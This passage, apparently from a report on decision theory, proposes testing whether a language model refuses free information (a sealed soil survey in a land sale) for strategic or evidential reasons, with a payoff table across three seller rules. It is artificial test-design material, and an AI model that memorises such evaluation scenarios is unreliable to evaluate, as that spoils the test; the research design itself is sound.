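The land sale from the beginning of this report would make a good test, because a model is less likely to recognise it than Newcomb's problem. The model buys land for a client and can either read the soil survey for free or leave it sealed. A simple program plays the seller, offering the warranty if it treats the buyer as uninformed and the harsh contract if it treats the buyer as informed. The experimenter changes only how the seller decides which way to treat the buyer, and tells the model how that decision is made.

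| What the seller goes by | Leaves the survey sealed | Reads the survey | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing whether the buyer has read it | 40 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| A coin toss | 20 | 22.5 | Reads | Reads |
| A prediction that is right 90% of the time | 36 | 8.5 | Reads | Refuses |

The payoffs in the last row are evidential expected values. In that case, a causal agent reads the survey because, whatever the seller has predicted, reading is free and lets the buyer accept the harsh contract when the soil is clean. An evidential agent refuses whenever the prediction is more than about 53% accurate. These versions apply the tests of whether anyone can see the refusal and whether the choice is evidence of something hidden.

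If a model refuses the information when the seller can see its choice but reads it when the seller decides by coin toss, that would suggest a strategic reason. Refusal in all three versions would suggest habit, confusion or a response to the wording. The experimenter should make refusing and reading equally easy and check beforehand that the model can work out the payoffs. The same choice should also be described in several ways, since Tafveez found that presentation alone can change decisions.

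If the seller's prediction comes from running another copy of the model, a functional agent will also refuse. John's warning light could distinguish a functional agent from an evidential one, since only the evidential agent would pay. A language model can start each round in a new conversation with no memory of the last, whereas a person would need a drug to forget the first round.
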